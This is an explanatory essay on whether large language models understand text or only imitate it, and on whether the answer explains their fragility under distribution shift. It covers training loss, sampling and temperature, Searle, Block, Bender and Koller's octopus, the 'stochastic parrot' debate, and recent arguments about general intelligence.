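# Do language models understand, or only imitate text, and does the answer explain their fragility?

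## What does a language model learn, and what does it sample?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how likely every possible next word is. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are built on these models. Developers train a model by having it predict each next word in an enormous body of text written by people. The finished model writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

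Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether a program made in this way understands anything, and about its failures. Some expect a skill learned by imitating text to fail on unfamiliar cases, while others think that predicting text well enough may require a lot of knowledge about what the text describes. Much of the argument depends on details of the procedure, and the basic ones are simple enough to work through by hand.

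### Tokens, prediction and loss

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In the examples below, every word is one token.

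In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. The text is mostly web pages, with books and Wikipedia mixed in. The training program compares each prediction with the token the writer used, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make that token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin liken this to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and hears the right answer after each mistake. Pretraining for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B adjusted 405 billion parameters over more than 15 trillion tokens.

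The loss measures the error of a prediction. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the corpus.

Now take a small corpus in which the words "the cup fell and" occur ten times. "Broke" follows 8 times and "bounced" follows 2 times. If a model gives "broke" the probability *q* and "bounced" the rest, its average loss over the ten cases is

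−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.50 at *q* = 0.8, and 0.93 at *q* = 0.99. It is lowest at exactly *q* = 0.8. So a model that puts nearly all its probability on "broke" has a higher loss than one that splits its probability evenly, and a perfect fit reproduces the text's frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss never reaches zero because the corpus continues the same four words in two different ways.

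The 0.8 describes what people wrote, not the result of dropping ten cups. People tend to mention a fall when something comes of it, so they seldom write about a cup that lands safely on a carpet. The number is still related to real cups, since "broke" is common in the corpus partly because cups do break. But the loss compares predictions only with text, so it would lead to 0.8 even if all ten sentences came from novels.

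The training loss does not distinguish facts from prejudices, so a language model can learn both. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of each. From suitable sentences, a model can learn that the square root of 4 is 2, or that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. From repeated sentences in which "he" follows "the professor said that", it can learn to associate professors with men.

### Drawing the next word

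To produce text, the program usually samples, which means it draws the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. For the cup, it could generate a random number between 0 and 1 and print "broke" if the number is below 0.8 and "bounced" otherwise. The program adds the word to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the longer text. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with "Once upon a time". The model gives "there" a very high probability, so the program will most likely draw it, and the next round then starts from "Once upon a time there".

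Developers can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw with a setting called temperature. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5 it squares the probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, or about 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling. At *T* = 2 it takes their square roots, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling. As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. High temperatures make rare tokens more likely. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) shows a passage that Mistral-7B, a small open model, generated at a temperature of 3. The passage starts with a professor on the phone and by the second sentence includes the phrase "one half a planet west".

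### Tables of counts and neural networks

Nothing so far requires a neural network. The cup probabilities could come from a table of counts. The probability of "broke", for example, would be the number of times "the cup fell and broke" occurs divided by the number of times "the cup fell and" occurs. But most possible long sequences of words have never occurred. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences, because people keep inventing new ones. If the small corpus lacks "the mug fell and", the estimate for any next word is zero divided by zero.

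One remedy is to look only at the last word or two. More context helps: on *Wall Street Journal* text, Jurafsky and Martin report that a count model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing among) falls from 962 with no context to 170 with one preceding word and 109 with two. But as the context grows, more of the table is empty. Shakespeare's vocabulary allows about 844 million word pairs, and according to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, 99.96 percent of them never occur in his works. The problem is worse with three words of context. After "It cannot be", the table for Shakespeare has only six continuations, and one sentence that Jurafsky and Martin's model generated, "It cannot be but so", comes directly from *King John*.

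A table with long contexts therefore mostly copies the corpus or has no counts to predict from. Engineers can replace the zero counts, but the simplest method, adding one to every count, gives "broke" and "Tuesday" the same probability after a context that never appears in the corpus.

A neural network computes probabilities instead of looking them up in such a table. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whatever the context. Training adjusts the lists along with the network's other parameters, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. If "mug" and "cup" have similar lists, the network can put most of its probability on "broke" after "the mug fell and", even though that phrase never appears in the corpus.

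Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the product of pretraining as an approximation to how language continues in a given context, "not a table of canned completions". Lin grants that models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones and boilerplate. Unlike a table of counts, though, a network can compute probabilities for contexts it never saw in training. It does so even when a context resembles nothing in its training, and the probabilities look the same whether or not they are any good.

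### The sampling claim

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, considers the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the reply "Neil Armstrong". He argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow that fragment, given how words are distributed in the vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. He treats "Twinkle twinkle" and a sentence about Frodo's return to the Shire in the same way. The Moon reply is about the real world, the Frodo reply is about an invented one and the "Twinkle" reply only completes a rhyme, but the model performs the same operation in all three cases. He adds that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

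This claim is about the bare model, not the systems developers build around it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) defines the model strictly as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. A chatbot wraps this function in a loop that draws tokens and another that takes turns with the user. Shanahan also rejects a reading that many took from his earlier paper, that such systems are "just" next-token predictors and so could never have beliefs. He now regrets writing that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would prefer "cast as".

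A question to a model is a question about how a fragment of text *would* continue, even if nobody has ever written that fragment. For the Moon sentence, the corpus more or less supplies the answer. When a fragment is new, the corpus contains no continuations to count, so the answer depends on how the network extends the patterns it has learned. Most of what people type into chatbots is probably new in this sense.

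It helps, then, to pull apart three things that the phrase "it only samples" runs together:

- The training objective is the loss. It fixes what counts as a good prediction and leaves open how the network arrives at one.
- The mechanism is the calculation that the trained network carries out between the incoming text and the outgoing probabilities. It might amount to matching stored phrases, or it might keep track of what fell and what it landed on. Finding out takes experiments on the network.
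- The random draw happens after the mechanism has finished. In an illustration from a University of Washington lecture, "The city of Paris is" continues under greedy decoding as "the capital of France" and under pure sampling as "accordion Tuesday gravel".

The random draw of a token matters least to the argument. A developer can switch it off by always taking the most likely token, and nobody would say that the model had thereby come to understand Paris. The dispute is about what the training objective implies about the mechanisms inside the model. Shanahan argued in 2022 that whatever mechanisms emerge inside the bare model, they cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model has no access to anything outside the text to check it against. That may be right, but the description of the training objective does not establish it.

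### Training after pretraining

Very few people use a base model, which is a model straight out of pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe three later stages of training, which differ in how much they still train the model to imitate text.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect many instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict the tokens of these as well. This is still imitation in the full sense, but the text is better chosen.

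In preference training, people (or sometimes another model) compare two answers to the same request, and training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It would be a stretch to call this copying, since neither answer has to be written by a person. But the standard is still human approval, and people can approve of wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes trains a model on tasks whose results can be checked. The textbook's example is a word problem about the total number of slices in two 16-slice pizzas and two 8-slice pizzas, which is 48. The model writes out its steps, a program checks the final number, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass. The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, so this stage is not imitation, although its attempts start from habits learned in pretraining. Developers use this training to produce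 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Lin stresses that all of these stages change the parameters set in pretraining rather than adding a separate filter. Suppose that developers reward a model for correct forecasts about rubber cups. The probability of "bounced" could rise from 0.2 to nearly 1 with no new sentences in the corpus, and it would then no longer reflect what people wrote. Shanahan notes that his point still holds after training on human feedback. It is less clear that it holds after training on outcomes, which bears on whether a model can outdo the people it learned from.

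### Fragility and distribution shift

A café cashier has learned the till by position, so she knows tea as the third button in the second row. One night the manager rearranges the buttons but keeps the label on each one. The cashier now faces cases that differ from the ones she learned on, which is called a distribution shift. She charges customers for soup when they order tea. Her performance is fragile because it collapses after a change that should not matter to anyone who grasped the job. A colleague who has always read the labels is a little slow for an hour but still charges correctly, so her competence is robust.

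Fragility is a property of the person or program that meets the shifted cases, not of the shift itself. Not every failure after a change is fragility. If the manager had asked both cashiers to work out a foreign tax refund, failing would have shown only that they had never learned how. Both cashiers rang up tea perfectly before the buttons moved, so no record of ordinary working days could have told them apart.

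Count models are an extreme case of dependence on training text. Jurafsky and Martin compare sentences generated from Shakespeare with sentences generated from the *Wall Street Journal* and find no shared sentences and almost no shared phrases. They conclude that a model of one is "pretty useless" for predicting the other. Large networks train on both and on nearly every kind of text in between, so it is much harder to tell which cases are new to them.

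The dispute over language models is about whether a system that predicts text in this way understands what the text says, and whether people can rely on it in unfamiliar cases. Answering one question does not settle the other. A pocket calculator is reliable without understanding anything, and a surgeon at the end of a double shift may understand a great deal and still be unreliable. Critics who call such models "stochastic parrots" often argue that they don't understand text and are therefore unreliable.

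## What would it take to understand?

Whether that inference holds depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. On some accounts, a system without understanding is bound to fail on unfamiliar cases, while on others it could answer every question correctly.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that correct answers are not enough for understanding in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He aimed it at programs that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never states this.

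Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. When Chinese symbols come in, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out, recognizing each symbol only by its shape. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either, and that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

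Some researchers who heard Searle describe the room answered that he is only one part of it, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, does understand Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this "systems reply" as the charge that the example makes us look at the wrong agent. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rules, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he would still understand no Chinese. Someone might object that a second system in his head understands it. Searle replies that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another.

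Searle infers that the system can't understand because it is just a part of him and he doesn't understand. This inference isn't safe in general, since a person's immune system can tell apart two strains of flu that the person can't. Searle would presumably reply that an immune system "tells apart" strains only metaphorically, as he says of a thermostat that "perceives" the temperature. But his argument then depends on the judgement that the memorised rules are like a thermostat, which the systems reply denies. No test of the answers could settle this, since Searle stipulates that they are perfect.

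To accept that a machine understands, Searle would require evidence that it has causal powers equal to a brain's. Better answers or a cleverer program would not count. He grants that understanding comes in degrees (he understands French less well than English, and German less well still), but he puts the computer's understanding at zero. The answers from his Chinese room never get worse, so someone who accepts his argument has no reason to expect language models to be fragile or to fail on any particular case.

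### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), also imagined a machine with flawless answers, but he traced its lack of intelligence to the particular way it produces them. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so Block's programmers list every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine has a sensible reply to anything a person might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the cleverness in its replies is the programmers'.

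Block compares his machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but nobody who knew his method would call him a chess genius. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Unlike Searle, he doesn't object to programs in general. He thinks a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, and so would Martians whose minds worked differently from ours. He admits he can't say much about what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than in its internal processes.

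Philosophers often call the machine "Blockhead". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose it as the null hypothesis about language models, so that we assume a model only retrieves stored text until the evidence shows otherwise.

A complete table is easy to rule out. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts just 20 tokens long. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible strings is

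50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters. If each parameter could somehow store a whole string, the model would still hold fewer than one string in 10⁸².

That count exaggerates how large the table must be, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That is still about 2,500 times as many sentences as Llama has parameters. The model's 15 trillion tokens of training text could contain at most 1.5 percent of them, even if a new one began at every token. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways.

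So a model that continues new text sensibly must compute most of its continuations from something much smaller than a list of them. This smaller thing could be a grasp of the subject, or a store of memorised passages and some crude rules for adapting them. Block suggests a hybrid with a small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s that imitates a psychiatrist. When a user mentions a father, ELIZA can reply with a question about what else comes to mind when the user thinks of him. The arithmetic also doesn't refute Block's conclusion, which requires only that the complete table be logically possible.

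Memorisation remains a serious explanation for any particular success. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels for huge numbers of examples, so there was no rule to discover. They still argue that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can also blend patterns from their training text into new output.

Block's complete table never fails during the hour of conversation it covers, although it has no intelligence. A partial table fails where an entry is missing, and a bag of tricks fails where none of the tricks fit. These gaps cause the fragility, so on Block's account one has to look inside a model to find out whether to expect it to be fragile.

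### Saying what would have happened otherwise

Another approach starts from what people can do when they understand something. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Alison Hills, also a philosopher, treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite Hills for the idea that understanding lets a person handle new circumstances and questions about what would happen in them.

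Suppose a teacher tells two pupils that a cup broke because it fell on a tiled floor. Both can repeat the sentence, but only one understands why the cup broke. When the teacher asks what would have happened on a thick carpet, that pupil says the cup would probably have survived, while the other says it would still have broken, because it fell.

The evidence here is a pattern of answers, regardless of whether a brain or a computer produces them. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a general framework of this kind, in which the questions, acceptable answers and required explanations can vary with the subject.

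This account ties understanding closely to robustness. A pupil who understands changes her answer when a carpet replaces the tiles, and keeps it when the cup is green instead of blue. A pupil with a fragile skill would get the answer wrong when the cup is green. If handling both kinds of change is part of understanding, then a system without understanding is unreliable more or less by definition. The critics' inference is then valid, but it no longer explains much, because saying that a model failed for lack of understanding comes close to saying that it failed because it was the kind of system that would fail.

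It is also hard to be sure that a test measures the ability and not something correlated with it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a benchmark of short arguments. In one item, the argument is that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the model has to choose whether this fits with the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it isn't. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as humans. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the dataset so that these clues no longer worked, BERT did little better than guessing.

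BERT failed when it was given better questions, but Block's machine would not, because its list includes a sensible answer to every question about carpets and green cups that fits into an hour. A defender of the ability account can either accept that the machine understands, which few people would find easy to believe, or add a condition on how a system arrives at its answers.

### Connections inside the model

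Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which requires its own form of organisation inside a model.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model has one internal representation for a thing, however it is described. "The Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a description in Korean would all activate the same representation. The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects these representations into facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and tracks changes in those facts. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which one compact mechanism produces many facts that the model would otherwise have to store separately. For example, a child who has learned long multiplication can work out both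 7 × 8 and 37 × 84, while a child who has only memorised the times tables can answer just the first.

The evidence for all this has to come from inside the model. Beckmann and Queloz want more than a correlation between internal states and what the text is about, because any system that compresses text efficiently will have some states that correlate in this way. A state that represents the bridge should respond to many kinds of references to it, respond most strongly only to the bridge, and contribute to what the model writes, so that changing the state changes the output. On some theories of concepts, it must also be possible to apply the state wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz think a model's states can meet this condition, because training selects them for particular functions, and a state with a function can fail to perform it. They argue that recent studies of model internals have found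 representations that pass several of these tests.

An internal state that stands for the bridge would be unlikely to persuade Searle, who would see it as one more symbol the model doesn't understand. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that such states serve some of the functions that concepts serve in people. A reader who thinks understanding requires more can still ask whether these states make a model more reliable.

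Their account makes a fairly definite prediction on that question. They hold that the higher mechanisms exist alongside memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb, and don't replace them. A model should then be robust on one task and fragile on the next, depending on which mechanism produces the answer. It could even be fragile on a subject it partly understands, because a shallow rule may still produce the answer.

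### Answerability, and what "stochastic parrot" can mean

When a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, she becomes answerable for the statement. The customer can ask for her reasons, she has to take the statement back if it is wrong, and a regulator can end her career over it. Some philosophers of language think that meaning and reasoning consist partly in being answerable in this way. On their view, a program that prints the same sentence has not asserted it, however accurate the program is, because it is not answerable for what it prints.

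On this account, understanding requires that other people can hold the speaker to what it says, which depends on laws and customs as well as on the speaker. Accuracy tests are therefore no evidence either way. A society could grant this standing to one copy of a model and refuse it to another, and both would still give the same answers, so the account predicts nothing about fragility.

Answerability is one of several ideas behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", which comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. People now use the phrase for at least seven claims, most of which imply little about whether a model will break.

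| What a person may mean by "stochastic parrot" | What follows about brittleness |
|---|---|
| The model only tracks which words tend to follow which | It should fail wherever its training text has no close match |
| Its skill is a surface pattern left over from training | It should collapse under distribution shift |
| Its internal steps are not real reasoning | Nothing, unless a task needs the missing steps |
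| It can't change its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | It should have trouble with new information, unless information in the prompt makes up for this |
| It is not answerable for what it says | Nothing |
| It has no goals of its own | Nothing |
| It has no consciousness or soul | Nothing |

The first claim describes a table of word counts much better than it describes a neural network. The second is directly about brittleness, and experiments can refute it. No experimental result could refute the last three, so they can't support predictions about a model's performance. Confusion arises when people use the same two words for different claims. An engineer may show that a model copes well with unfamiliar cases, and a critic may answer that nobody can hold it to its promises. Both can be right, and neither has given the other a reason to change their mind.

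### The argument from breadth

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. The four had worked together at the University of California San Diego, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to a summary for the university by Erika Johnson, they define general intelligence as ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). Their definition does not require perfection, a body or a humanlike way of thinking.

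They arrange the evidence in levels. The first is roughly what it takes to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They say the best models have reached the first two. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges thought the model GPT-4.5 was human 73 percent of the time, more often than they thought the actual humans were.

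Chen and his co-authors, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, and do not "peer inside their heads." They want the same standard for machines. They also say that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed, which is close to the ability account.

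In a comment under the *Daily Nous* article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the lookup table to object to this. He adds that we never judge people by their behaviour alone, because we also know that they are human and have brains like ours, and that it is reasonable to use this knowledge. He is right that it counts as evidence. But if a system isn't built like us, we only lack one reason to think that it understands. That doesn't give us a reason to think that it doesn't.

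Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. He argues that we do not fully know how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that language models work by the "statistical optimization of token prediction". He concludes that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, without appealing to understanding. But the quoted phrase describes only the training objective, not the mechanism inside the trained network. His argument would also imply that nobody had ever understood anything if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, and we would not accept that conclusion.

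A third group of critics looks at reliability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on many benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a system copes with novelty. They describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This comparison is better evidence than their economic figures. The small share of firms that report worthwhile returns from AI, for example, could have many causes besides a lack of intelligence. Their general point seems right to the extent that breadth differs from robustness, since a system can do a thousand familiar tasks well and still fail when any of them changes slightly. Experiments would have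 to show whether current models fail this way, and the answer may change from one generation of models to the next.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers build these systems to produce the signs of thought, so using the same signs to judge them is circular. That is a good objection to a Turing test, but it is weaker for tasks whose results can be checked independently, and Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds some faults in the *Nature* comment's argument but objects more to its question.

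### More than one kind of understanding

Researchers in the field were split well before this exchange. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked whether respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 respondents, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that the question is hard partly because people assume there is only one kind of understanding. They describe human understanding as relying on concepts, which are compact models of cause and effect. People build these from little data and use them to explain things and to imagine how they could have gone differently. Language models learn statistical correlations on an enormous scale. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call these correlations shortcuts if they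 turned out to support the same abilities, or abilities that people don't have. They mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a possible case of an alien form of intuition. They suggest that the statistical kind of understanding may suit problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while the human kind may suit problems with little data but clear causes.

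They regard brittleness as a key sign that earlier AI systems lacked understanding. If there are several kinds of understanding, though, a strange mistake is harder to interpret. It may show that a system understands nothing, or that its understanding fails in different places from ours. A tourist who speaks fluent textbook Spanish may follow a lecture on tax law but be lost at a family dinner. Psychological tests designed for people don't settle the matter, because they are valid only if whoever passes does so in roughly the way people do.

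If every success counts as a new kind of understanding, then Block's machine has a kind of understanding too, and the word no longer rules anything out. To avoid this, Mitchell and Krakauer call for methods that reveal the mechanisms behind a performance as well as the performance itself.

They also leave open the more basic question of whether language models are the kind of thing that can understand at all. A model connects words with other words, whereas people connect them with experience. In their example, a language model can use the word "tickle" correctly in any number of sentences, but it has never felt one. Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller define understanding as getting from a person's words to what the person meant to communicate, and they argue that text alone can't teach a system to do this.

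## Can text alone teach what words are about?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language from its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the hand movements of a signed language. Meaning links a form to something outside language. They write it as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey or achieve by using it. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. When someone calls "Open the window!", the listener has to work out which window the speaker means and that the speaker wants it open.

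Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same across uses, and listeners combine it with what they know about the situation. If a photographer asks a man to "do a Napoleon", he has to know that the name refers to the emperor and infer from the situation that he should pose with a hand tucked inside his coat.

A model in pretraining receives only the *e* half of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", however large the model or its training data. Searle allowed his Chinese Room to give perfect answers, but Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough test.

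### The octopus

The paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*. Its best-known part is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time he can predict B's answers to A with great accuracy. He also notices that some words appear in similar places, and may learn to swap them for one another. Still, if he were shown a coconut and a mango, he couldn't tell which was the coconut.

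O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B. Small talk goes well because it is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are. But B often answered messages about rope and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller attribute this to A, who assumes that anyone who writes English means something by it and supplies the meaning herself.

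Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks O how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that he would fail the Turing test here if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed. When they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

In Bender and Koller's story, O can't pick out a coconut and can't give useful advice about a bear. Their argument depends on getting from the first claim to the second, which they do by saying that a task like A's requires an accurate mapping from words to things in the world. But A asked for words, and to write "sharpen the longer stick and keep it pointed at the bear", O needs to know how sticks, sharpness and bears relate to one another, which he might learn from other people's sentences. Most people who know what to do about a bear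 read it somewhere. They have also seen pictures of bears, but it isn't obvious that the pictures improve their advice.

Language models learn from far more text than O, who has only ever listened to two islanders chatting. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say. Without grasping meaning, they argue, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a neural network can compute replies it never stored, so memorising isn't the only alternative to grasping meanings in their sense.

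The octopus paper's predictions about behaviour have not held up. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post from 2026, recalls that the paper also described completing "Three plus five equals" as beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which was only pretrained, could add two-digit numbers the year the paper came out. None of this affects the claim that O, the octopus, can't pick out the coconut.

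Two narrower tests in the paper avoid the problem of advice. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous and patently unfair. They attribute the unfairness to the training data, which lacks exactly what a person who knows the language has.

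### The parrot passage and two later readings

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) state this view briefly in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about other topics, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in web text. They write that a language model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", and that it does so "without any reference to meaning". They then warn that people readily mistake fluent text in their own language for a message from somebody accountable for it.

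The passage combines a claim about method (haphazard stitching) with a conclusion about meaning from the octopus paper. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reads the claim about method as a description of count models and calls it outdated. A commenter objects that the 2021 paper clearly distinguishes count models from neural networks and makes only the weaker claim that both learn to predict tokens from context. The commenter thinks this claim is correct for base models but no longer applies after later training.

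Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, calls it a description, not an empirical hypothesis. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", distinguishes language models from the "AI systems" that developers build around them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that she does not count those systems as stochastic parrots.

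Both readings make the phrase easier to defend but less useful for making predictions. Neither helps an engineer work out whether a chatbot will mishandle an unusual tax return. Even as a description, the phrase could be wrong, since "haphazardly" would not fit a network that turned out to keep track of what its text describes. On Mitchell's reading, the phrase applies to a component that few people use on its own.

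In a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in March 2025, Bender said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). Bubeck thought that benchmarks don't show understanding and that one has to probe a system in conversation. Bender's demand for open data seems fair even to someone who rejects her theory of meaning, because without the training text, nobody outside the company can tell whether a good answer about bears is new or copied from a hiking guide.

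### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to language models without relying on a theory of meaning. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview, he says that a world model can predict what will happen, whereas a language model can predict what a person would say. In his view, a system does not gain a world model by mimicking people who have one.

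Sutton adds that a language model has no ground truth. An animal predicts what will follow from an action, acts, and finds out whether the prediction was right. A language model's training text contains what somebody wrote in a situation, but doesn't show whether that was the right thing to do. Patel points out that you can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agrees that it will produce an answer, but says this isn't a prediction in a substantive sense, because the model won't be surprised or change if the user does something else.

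The complaint about surprise concerns learning, and it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. A printed tide table doesn't change when a storm pushes the sea higher than forecast, but it still predicts the sea, not merely what an almanac editor would write. Being unable to improve its predictions is a serious defect in a system, but the system can still make predictions about the world.

Patel replied at greater length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He accepts that pretraining teaches a model what a human was likely to say. He thinks this obviously gives the model a useful starting point for learning from ground truth, which is what matters to him. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he argues that they couldn't have done this from scratch, because an untrained network would never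 have produced a correct proof to reward. He thinks it is mostly a matter of words whether the starting point is called a world model or a model of humans.

Mathematics is a favourable example for Patel. Sutton had already said in the interview that it is different, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by calculating, but has to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them. A reader quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* also noticed that Patel's standard for intelligence was doing science and engineering, while Sutton's was a human infant.

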